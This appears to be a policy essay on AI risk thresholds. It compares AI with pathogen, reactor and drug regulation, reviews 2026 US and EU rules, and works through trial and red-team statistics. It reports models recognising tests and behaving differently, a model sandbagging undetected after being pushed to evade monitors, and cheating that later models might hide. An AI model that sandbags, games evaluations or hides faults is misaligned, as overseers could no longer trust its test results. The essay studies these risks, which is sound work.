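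The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link this awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

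Experiments that alter a model's internal signals are more informative because they can show cause and effect. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment that suppressed the signals associated with evaluation awareness. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but changed little in other respects. Ordinary tests may therefore make the model look slightly safer than it is. Anthropic suggests that the model may instead check whether a request is a test as part of spotting misuse, which it would also do with real users. Anthropic again found seemingly modest effects for Opus 4.8.

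These effects are small, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator has already declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

A capability threshold would be most vulnerable to sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. OpenAI reports that when it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being caught. This does not show that Astra sandbags without being pushed to, but a low score is harder to trust if a model could produce it on purpose without the developer noticing.

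Good behaviour by an AI model is also harder to interpret than a drop in side effects in a drug trial. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was so easy to see, because OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since the model could have learned to hide them.

### Would an FDA for AI work?

Carpenter and Ezell use "approval regulation" to mean a system in which a company must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. They identify six conditions that help this system work for drugs and consider how well AI meets them.

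| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to regulate | The law defines a new drug | Extra training or a new scaffold can change the risk |
| Identifiable companies | High costs and patents make them visible | The largest are well known, but smaller developers and firms that adapt models may not be |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known side effects and large samples | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
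| Testing that outsiders can observe | Companies register trials and consult outside scientists | Developers share and document tests inconsistently |
| Development that outsiders can observe | Doctors and insurers make secret sales difficult | Large training runs need conspicuous amounts of computing, but small changes do not |
| A supportive industry and professions | A manageable number of firms, and doctors who control prescriptions | Similar institutions are at an early stage |

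Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement one of the two greatest obstacles. The other is that AI testers mostly lack the large samples and well-defined risks that drug regulators work with. This second obstacle is harder to fix by law, because a government can require developers to report their tests, but that would not make scores on a biology quiz predict attacks.

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible. The American law of 1906 let the government inspect most drugs and remove them from sale, but not approve them first. The government gained that power in the 1930s, and in 1962 drugmakers were first required to prove that their drugs worked. Statistics and pharmacology improved along the way, partly because regulators needed them. AI regulation could develop gradually too, starting with registration and incident reports. But Carpenter and Ezell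 acknowledge that this is a poor strategy if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

### Manheim's case against the biological comparison

Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, argues that the differences between the two risks are more compelling than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change slowly, have evolved defences and have been studied extensively. AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, courts, politics and the economy, few of which were built to resist it.

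He also argues that society is better prepared for disease than for AI. It has health services, a treaty against biological weapons and decades of experience in making laboratories safer. Laboratory researchers mostly accept safety rules because an accident could infect them first. He found that AI had no agreed standards and no body to receive incident reports, and that many AI researchers opposed safeguards.

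Manheim's argument about how AI can do harm still holds, and it supports the earlier point that nobody can list all the harms. The argument about institutions is less accurate now, because the EU's AI Act requires some developers to report serious incidents and large developers publish safety frameworks. These measures are weaker than the biosafety system, but some of the weakness Manheim described was due to AI governance being new.

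In the comments, Steven Byrnes objected to adding up similarities and differences at all. He argued that two things can be alike in one respect and unlike in another, so a comparison should focus on the respect an argument relies on. Manheim replied that careful comparisons are fine, and that he was criticizing the bare claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens.

Byrnes makes the stronger argument here, and his test is easy to apply to Anthropic's safety levels. Anthropic borrowed from biosafety the idea that greater danger calls for stronger containment, which holds whether or not a model resembles a microbe. It could not borrow the list of agents, because a laboratory can look up a known virus and learn roughly how it behaves, while a developer can learn very little about a new model from its name.

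### The older fields fail at the edges too

Defenders of the comparison can reply that critics hold AI to a standard that no field meets. An altered virus is no longer the agent on the list, the designers at Fukushima relied on a bad estimate, and a surrogate endpoint can improve while patients get worse. Regulators in those fields kept their fixed criteria and added safeguards for the cases those criteria handled badly. NIH's draft would make laboratories wait for a decision on unclassified agents, the NRC required portable pumps, and the FDA can demand further trials. AI regulators could likewise set criteria in advance where possible and use judgement for the rest.

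Hatz (2025) takes the reply further in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including weapons. Many of these works do not need the two to be alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, and some use the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments can consider radical options. Others learn from the differences. If a policy worked for nuclear technology because inspectors could track uranium, asking why it would fail for software is a way to find something else they could track. Several works identify computer chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. The comparison with uranium still has limits, because chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and a finished model can be copied.

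Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI, so her sample probably over-represents people who found the comparison useful. Her point about differences is still sound, because a regulator can learn from a failed comparison which property is missing, though not where to set the pass mark.

The reply is right that these properties are matters of degree, but AI testers meet the hard cases more often than it implies. Most laboratories that check the list of select agents have an ordinary sample of a known microbe, and few have an altered virus. AI developers most need their thresholds for their newest model, which people know least about. Fixed tests can still clear models far below a threshold, and a successful break-in can show that a model is above one. For models in between, developers have had to rely on judgement.

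| Property | Pathogens | Reactors | Drugs | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same object in test and use | Usually, unless it mutates or someone alters it | Mostly, with recorded changes | Yes, at a fixed dose | Weak: harnesses and tools change what it can do |
| Harms can be listed | Mostly: disease in known hosts | The harm is known, but some routes to it are missed | Mostly, though rare side effects appear late | Partly: some harms are named, but its uses are open-ended |
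| Measure linked to harm | Good for known agents, poor for new ones | Strong for cladding, weaker for whole accidents | Strong for deaths and illness, variable for surrogates | Weak for biology quizzes, better for cyberattacks |
| Evidence before decision | Yes for known agents, no for new experiments | Usually, because the law requires it | Usually, though some studies come after approval | Often not: releases are frequent, and harm may come before release |
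| No reaction to the test | Yes | Yes for equipment, no for operators | Yes for the molecule; blinding deals with patients' reactions | Increasingly doubtful: models often recognise tests, with mixed evidence on the effects |

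## How much depends on who writes and enforces the criterion?

One explanation for the trouble AI developers have had with their thresholds is the nature of AI models. Another is that nobody else controls the thresholds. A power company can't rewrite the 2,200°F limit and a drug company can't approve its own drug, but an AI developer writes its own thresholds, judges its own models and can change the wording when it likes. If this second explanation matters most, a government could fix much of the problem by taking over those jobs, even with today's tests.

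In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, written for the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable. Companies must then show that their products are safe enough, and outside inspectors check them at the start and repeatedly afterwards. AI developers mostly govern themselves, under a system Özcan describes as a "loosely defined state or condition" that may or may not lead to a loosely defined response.

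### Author, judge and veto

| | US biosafety | Nuclear power | Drugs | AI companies' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Federal agencies | The NRC | Congress and the FDA set the standard of evidence; the company proposes the endpoint | The developer |
| Judge | Mostly the institution's own committee | The NRC | The FDA | The developer's executives |
| Burden of proof | Scientist and institution assess the risk before work starts | The company must show that the plant is safe | The company must show that the drug is safe and works | Whatever the developer has promised |
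| Veto | Funders can refuse money; work on select agents needs federal registration | No operation without a licence | No sale without approval | None outside the company |
| Penalty | Loss of funding, or prosecution over select agents | Fines, or an order to shut down | Seizure, fines or prosecution | Bad publicity, unless a law applies |
| Changing the text | Usually after public comment | After public comment; opponents can seek a hearing on a licence | Congress and the FDA change the standard; the company must tell the FDA if it changes a trial's plan | The developer, at any time |

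Even in the strict fields, outsiders do not always write the criterion. Drug companies propose their own primary endpoints, and power companies develop the computer models whose results the NRC compares with its limits. But in both fields, a regulator outside the company reviews the evidence and can refuse approval.

A criterion's effect also depends on what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the 1938 US drug law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the US market in 1960 and 1961 by repeatedly telling the company that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the clock. Elsewhere the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve each new drug before it could be sold, so missing evidence now counts against the company.

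Anthropic's record helps to separate the two explanations. The company rewrote its threshold for novel weapons two weeks before it released Mythos 5, and it has dropped its earlier rule that a model counts as over the threshold when there is doubt. Weak tests gave it a motive for both changes, but it could make them only because it wrote its own rules. But a regulator would have found it just as hard to tell whether Mythos 5 could replace a world-leading specialist, and could only have decided whether that doubt should count against the company.

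### Biosafety as the weak case

Much of US biosafety lacks a strong outside judge, because the rules bind laboratories only through their funding and local committees do most of the judging. Laboratories around the world still use the four biosafety levels, which suggests that criteria can last without a regulator with a veto.

One reason they haven't may be that laboratory staff are the first people an accident would infect, as Manheim pointed out. Another is that a university that depends on federal grants can hardly refuse their conditions, so the funding rule works almost like a law for it. Voluntary and half-voluntary rules seem to have been better at spreading the vocabulary of biosafety than at producing consistent decisions, since practitioners complain of wildly different interpretations. The select agent list is more consistent, but it is both backed by legal penalties and easy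 to look things up in, so its consistency doesn't show which of the two matters more.

Neither reason applies well to AI. A developer's staff are not especially at risk if a stranger misuses their model, and the large developers get their money from customers and investors. Government contracts are the closest equivalent to research grants, but a company can give up a contract and still release its model.

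### Did approval create the evidence?

In AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Amy Kapczynski, who sat on the project's advisory council, responds to people who would put off regulating AI models until better tests exist. She has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company can't sell a drug without approval, and it can't get approval without evidence, so it pays for the research. The FDA publishes much of what it learns, and a field of expertise has grown up around the process. AI may be opaque for the same reason drugs once were, in which case good tests will come after regulation.

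The history of drug regulation gives this some support. Thousands of medicines were already on sale when Congress began requiring proof that drugs work, and the FDA had outside experts review them. By 1984 the agency had classed 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051 as ineffective, with the rest undecided. Companies had sold the ineffective ones for years without having to find out whether they worked.

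But scientists already knew how to produce the kind of evidence that Congress demanded in 1962. British researchers had published a randomised trial of streptomycin, a treatment for tuberculosis, in 1948. By contrast, nobody has designed the measurement of catastrophic risk that an AI regulator would demand.

The AI Now Institute partly concedes this. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, but it thinks FDA-style checks best suit particular applications, such as a product built for one purpose. It sees "potentially intractable challenges" in applying them to the underlying general-purpose model, especially in listing the possible harms in advance. It suggests regulators might learn more from how governments handle systemic risk in finance.

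Others doubt that a regulator could do the job at all. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, objected that it "relies on measurement and definitions that do not exist". Testers have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or even whether a model helps with biological weapons. Under the proposal, a federal testing centre would develop the methods later, together with the companies it is supposed to measure. Ball argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body, and that it would hold too much power and attract too much political pressure. Ball helped to draft the Trump administration's AI plan and has since joined OpenAI, which has an interest in whether AI is licensed, but AI Now makes a similar point about scope.

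If the critics are right, an official who decides whether a model helps "significantly" will exercise the same discretion that a company's chief executive does now, so the decision will not rest on a criterion fixed in advance. Giving the decision to an official might still be an improvement, because the official isn't trying to sell the model.

Kapczynski's argument is persuasive for evidence that is missing because nobody will pay for it. METR's shortage of long tasks is an example, and so is poor elicitation. A company that couldn't sell its model until it had done this work would do it quickly. The argument is much weaker for evidence that nobody can get however much they spent, such as how many people would attempt a biological attack if a model made it easier. Without such evidence, a regulator with a veto would have to block every advanced model or accept a proxy. It would probably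 accept a proxy, as the FDA often does with surrogate endpoints, and companies would then have good reason to study the proxy and perhaps to game it.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Even a perfect test would not settle how much danger to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that in a democracy this choice belongs to the public and its representatives, and that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken it over. Both work at the AI Now Institute and write mainly about military uses of AI.

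Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and a founder of risk analysis, thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate a risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the everyday risks people normally accept. He also suggested a design target at least a thousand times lower, or at most 1 in 10 million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later goal of 5 in 10 million falls between the two.

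Starr also saw that adding up harm involves a choice of values. One person disabled for a year and 365 people disabled for a day add up to the same number of lost days, but many people think the first case is worse. A similar choice is implicit in current proposals for AI. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a pending US House bill, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 60 people would count, but 6,000 deaths in separate small accidents would not. There are good reasons to treat catastrophes separately, but they are not technical, so voters are as entitled to weigh them as engineers are.

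Khlaaf and Myers West are right that public bodies decided how much risk to accept from nuclear reactors and drugs, but they make the history sound more orderly than it was. Commercial reactors had been running in the United States for almost 30 years before the NRC adopted its numerical goals. The FDA has no fixed limit on how many patients a drug may harm, because it weighs the harm against the benefit.

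If Congress decided that no model may add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 50 people, somebody would still have to work out whether a given model exceeds that limit. Koessler and colleagues thought such estimates too unreliable to determine a release decision. But a public limit would stop developers from both choosing the acceptable level of harm and estimating the risk.

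### What binds AI developers at the end of 2026

Most of the law on frontier AI holds companies to criteria they wrote themselves. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic abilities, and then to follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. The AI Now Institute complains that such fines become a routine business expense.

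The case for the law is that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own practices, makes them disclose evidence and lets officials check their claims. Lawmakers can later use what they learn. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Ball, has joined OpenAI.) The law is a mild version of Kapczynski's idea, because it compels disclosure but gives the state no power to refuse a release.

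The law makes it harder to change a threshold quietly, because a company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. But a company that rewrote a threshold two weeks before a release, as Anthropic did with CB-2, could legally wait until two weeks after the release to publish its reasons.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

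The European Union has stronger powers, including a veto that applies after a model is released. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and request corrective measures, which can include withdrawing a model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

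The Commission still lacks its own criterion for what is too dangerous. The Act's cut-off of 10²⁵ operations determines only which models get the extra duties. Most companies follow a voluntary code of practice, under which they set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example of the judgements this leaves to companies. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra can do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model was able to help when it refused. This was the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but nobody required it to do either. Lena thinks fixed official standards are unrealistic because the technology moves too fast. She would instead have the Commission list the points where companies make such judgements and require them to explain each one.

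Companies can satisfy several of these laws with much the same text. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code, and described its existing Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

The White House accord of 29 September is weaker still. It consists of voluntary commitments by six technology companies on controls and audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign, so the accord may eventually matter in court.

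| Instrument | Who decides when a model is too dangerous | What the authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, in a published framework | Seek fines if it breaks its own framework |
| EU AI Act | Mainly the developer, but the Commission can step in | Test the model, fine the company, or have the model withdrawn |
| White House accord | The developer | Nothing under the accord itself |
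| Executive Order 14409 | Not public | Nothing under the order itself |

### A judge without published criteria

The last row of the table describes the closest the United States has come to having an outside judge of frontier models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, directs officials to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

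Of a criterion's six parts, the public knows who the judge is and roughly what kind of object the government judges. The measure and the cut-off are secret, and the order states no consequence for a model that does badly. The cut-off determines only which models the government reviews, so it has the same modest purpose as the EU's count of operations.

The system was supposed to be voluntary, but in June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government used export controls to bar foreigners, including those living in the United States, from the company's newest models. Anthropic said it had no practical way to shut out only foreigners, so it turned the models off for everyone for 19 days. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, another private organisation had claimed that users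 could get around Fable's protections, and the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report from expert testers. OpenAI then limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks, reportedly because the White House asked.

These events came before the government had finished its review framework, so they aren't a fair test of it, but they show why a company might hesitate to decline a voluntary review. The Cato Institute calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". It dislikes the FDA's approach too, but argues that the FDA at least must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers that Congress has defined.

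In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, accepts that the government should review dangerous models before release. But she objects that without published thresholds, time limits and written reasons, the outcome depends on relationships and often on politics. She recommends the approach that export rules took to encryption, where the government published the key length at which controls applied but kept its assessment methods classified. Under that approach, an AI developer could predict before the end of training whether it would face a review.

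Key length is an unusually convenient measure for encryption, and there is no equivalent number for an AI model's hacking ability. De Mooy suggests publishing a threshold for computation or capability as a first screen, though she acknowledges that developers can get under a computation limit. She also wants the model released by default if the government does not finish its review in time. That would protect companies from endless delay, but it would put the burden of proof back on the reviewer, as in drug approval before 1962.

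The government finished the framework by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither side has to publish the results, or even say whether a company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot check this. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was not even clear which models it covers. Secrecy may also favour the largest companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these companies had seen the framework while open-source developers mostly had not, and that a coalition of left and right wanted it published.

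The best defence of the secrecy is in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The columnist agrees that nobody would accept secret methods for approving drugs, but he thinks the government has no mature standard to hide. In his view, the review mostly gives the government early warning of new cyber abilities, and it is sensible to keep those warnings secret.

He may well be right, and there is good reason to keep test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them. A secret pass mark is harder to justify. If there is no pass mark, a company that the government holds back has not failed any specific standard, and the discretion has moved from the company to the state, as critics of regulation expect.

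### Proposals for a veto

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the US government block an AI model on defined grounds. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relying on Politico's reporting, says the government could do so only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

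Anthropic's bill has an outside author, an outside judge and a veto. It sets a number for how bad the harm must be but uses only adjectives for how likely it must be, so the judge would have to interpret words that are vague in the same way as "significantly". The government would have to prove its case, so when nobody can tell whether a product is dangerous, the bill would leave it on the market, whereas the FDA's rules would keep it off. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

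The bill would also override some state laws, including California's. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned about the earlier proposal that if Congress cancels state laws before federal officials have working tests, neither set of rules will function for a while. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her party won both houses of Congress in November, which improves her version's chances.

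A California state report of 16 November recommends mandatory standards for AI, which licensed private organisations would turn into tests, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could also halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court afterwards. The legislature would have to approve all these powers and standards first. Here too, the state would need evidence of danger before halting a model, so the developer of a poorly understood model would get the benefit of the doubt.

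A veto also works only on the companies it can reach. The FDA can keep a drug from American patients because somebody has to make it, ship it and usually prescribe it. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* points out that the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and that anyone can download and run most of them. It estimates that China's shortage of chips and American efforts to stop copying will delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by a year at most. An American regulator that refused to allow a model's release until it had the evidence might therefore have about a year to collect it.

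## Can an AI evaluation be pre-specified like a drug trial?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing so far to a drug trial of AI models. The researchers took random assignment, blinding and a primary endpoint from medicine, and based their analysis plan on ICH's guidance about estimands. Planning and running one good trial of whether AI helps people with dangerous laboratory work takes roughly a year.

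### 153 novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they use harmless materials. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

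The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success about a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely.

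Someone could cite the cell task to raise an alarm, since the difference there was significant among people who attended nearly every session, or cite the 5.2% to reassure the public. Because the researchers had named the endpoint beforehand, nobody could claim that either of these was the trial's main result.

| Fixed before the trial began | Settled or changed later |
|---|---|
| The primary endpoint | The full analysis plan, registered after the start but before anyone analysed the results by group |
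| A test for benefit in one direction only | The exact statistical test, because so few people succeeded |
| A target of about 75 people per group | Some pass marks, including the one for producing virus particles |
| Random assignment, with assessors who did not know the groups | The models, as companies released new ones |

After the eight weeks ended, the researchers cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little DNA to reach it. The researchers were still blinded, but a lower mark can raise the success rate in both groups. That would matter if a policy required safeguards once, say, 10% of novices succeeded.

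Hong and colleagues were asking about the best AI available, so it made sense to give participants GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Adding models partway through is harder to justify in a trial meant to judge a particular product. Biogen's change of dose partway through its Alzheimer's trials caused similar trouble.

The trial was also too small. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the much lower rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The missed endpoint is therefore weak evidence that AI did not help.

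The main models were already old when the results came out in February 2026. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use. They report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. A new trial might well find a larger effect, though better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work.

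Results also depend heavily on the type of task. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet.

### A hypothetical protocol

Hong and colleagues had a test and a pass mark, but their plan did not oblige any developer to act on the result. The table gives an invented example of a plan that would. Its numbers illustrate what a developer would have to decide.

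| Item | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Model | One version, with its instructions and tools frozen for the whole trial |
| Elicitation | Safety filters off for the trial; 20 hours of training in using AI for everyone before random assignment |
| Participants | 282 adults with no more than two weeks of laboratory experience, half with AI and the internet, half with the internet alone |
| Primary endpoint | Finishing three core tasks with harmless materials in eight weeks, as judged by assessors who do not know the groups; people who drop out count as failures |
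| Cut-off | A rise of 10 percentage points in the success rate |
| Stopping rule | One early look, when half the participants have finished. Stop if the AI group is ahead with a p-value below 0.005. Never stop early to clear the model |
| First to see the results | An independent committee, which then informs the developer and a government institute on the same day |
| If the 95% confidence interval for the rise lies entirely below 10 points | The developer may loosen its biology filters for this version |
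| If it does not | The filters stay on |
| If the AI group is ahead with a p-value below 0.005 at the early look, or 0.048 at the end | The filters stay on, and the developer may not publish the model's weights |

The values 0.005 and 0.048 are the O'Brien–Fleming boundaries for two looks. The early look lets the committee act quickly on a large effect and barely changes the number of people needed.

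That number depends on the success rate without AI, the rise that would cause concern, and the power of the trial. Suppose 5% of people succeed with the internet alone and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, testing at the 5% level. The average of the two rates is 10%, and the number needed in each group is

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85))² ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)²

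The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The square roots are 0.4243 and 0.4183, so the numerator is about 1.401. Dividing by 0.01 gives 140.1, which rounds up to 141 people per group.

A developer that wanted to detect a rise from 5% to only 10% would need about 435 participants per group. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least 95% power for such trials, because missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. With 95% power, detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes 231 participants per group, about three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

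The elicitation row is the hardest to write well. In the 2025 trial, all participants had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Longer training might make participants use AI more like a determined attacker would, but no one knows how much training is enough.

### Who should get the benefit of the doubt?

A drug company must show a benefit to claim success, so it has a reason to run a large, careful trial. An AI developer that needed safeguards only if a trial showed uplift would have the opposite incentive. A small, careless trial would probably find no significant difference, and the developer could then release its model without the safeguards.

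The protocol avoids this by keeping the filters on unless the trial rules out a rise of 10 points. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers who find no significant difference test whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand, rather than treat that result as proof of safety.

Those limits have to be set before the trial, because anyone who sets them afterwards will know which result each one gives. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the 95% interval for the effect on the primary endpoint ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. The whole interval is below that limit, so the 2025 models would have passed. They would not have passed with a twofold limit, which falls inside the interval.

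The next table shows the approximate chance that safeguards end up in place under each of the two rules in the hypothetical trial with 141 people per group. The calculation leaves out the early look.

| True success rate with AI (5% without it) | Safeguards only if the trial shows uplift | Safeguards unless it rules out a 10-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 8% | 17% | 40% |
| 10% | 36% | 70% |
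| 15% | 80% | 97% |

If the model really raises success to 15%, the usual rule misses it one time in five and the reversed rule about one time in 30. But the reversed rule also raises many false alarms. A model that raises success from 5% to 8%, well under the limit, would keep its filters 40% of the time.

Those filters can block biologists who are doing harmless work, and this will do more harm as models become more useful to science. One of the researchers who ran the 2025 trial, writing for METR (2026), suggests that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because experience with real users can reduce wrongly refused questions. Access for vetted laboratories would also help. A developer that still finds the filters too restrictive could pay for a larger trial, which would be more likely to clear a harmless model.

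The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kaur (2026) gives a rule for this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should release a model only when the odds that it is dangerous are no higher than 1 to 100. The 100 is a value judgement, and a developer with a launch date may choose a lower number than the public would.

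### What a clean record proves

Many safety tests use a red team instead of novices. The team sends a model dangerous requests and counts how often it gives harmful help. The developer may then report that the model never did, and Kaur works out how much evidence of safety such a report provides.

A developer needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its model gives harmful help less than once in every 10,000 requests of some kind. The arithmetic is the same as for the 59 runs in nuclear licensing, with 0.9999 to the power 29,956 coming to just under 5%. If the model passes all 520 harmful requests in a widely used set, the developer can conclude with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 174.

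Even 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular model. If people made a million such requests, about 100 would succeed.

These figures hold only if the tests are independent, which they rarely are. Test writers often start from a few templates and reword them, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Thirty thousand prompts would then be equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones, and a developer would need about 102,000 to support the original claim.

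This problem is extreme when an expert adapts each attack to the model's last reply. Kaur counts the whole series of attacks as one test, even if it includes a hundred prompts.

One good campaign can still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, that result is nine times as likely for an acceptable model (90%) as for a dangerous one (10%), so the odds of danger fall by a factor of nine. If a second team breaks 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns by that team would lower the odds less than one failure by the first.

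Developers therefore need to know how a red team performs against models with known abilities. Kaur notes that they often build models suitable for this comparison but almost never publish the red team's success rate against them. The calculation would be too optimistic if a model recognised the test and hid its abilities.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and the failure rates in the examples are assumed. The main benefit is that a developer can calculate before testing what a clean result would allow it to claim. It could then register the type of harm, the rate it wants to rule out, how it will choose prompts and the result on which release will depend. If the harm is too rare for any feasible number of tests, the developer would know in advance that it needed a different kind of evidence.

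### Tripwires and warning levels

Statistics cannot tell a developer which abilities deserve a threshold. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, offers five criteria for choosing a "tripwire", his word for an ability that should trigger strong safeguards:

- it is part of a plausible way for AI to harm society;
- the safeguards against it are difficult or expensive;
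- without them, the damage could be enormous, with a real chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion;
- its description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test;
- models might acquire it fairly soon.

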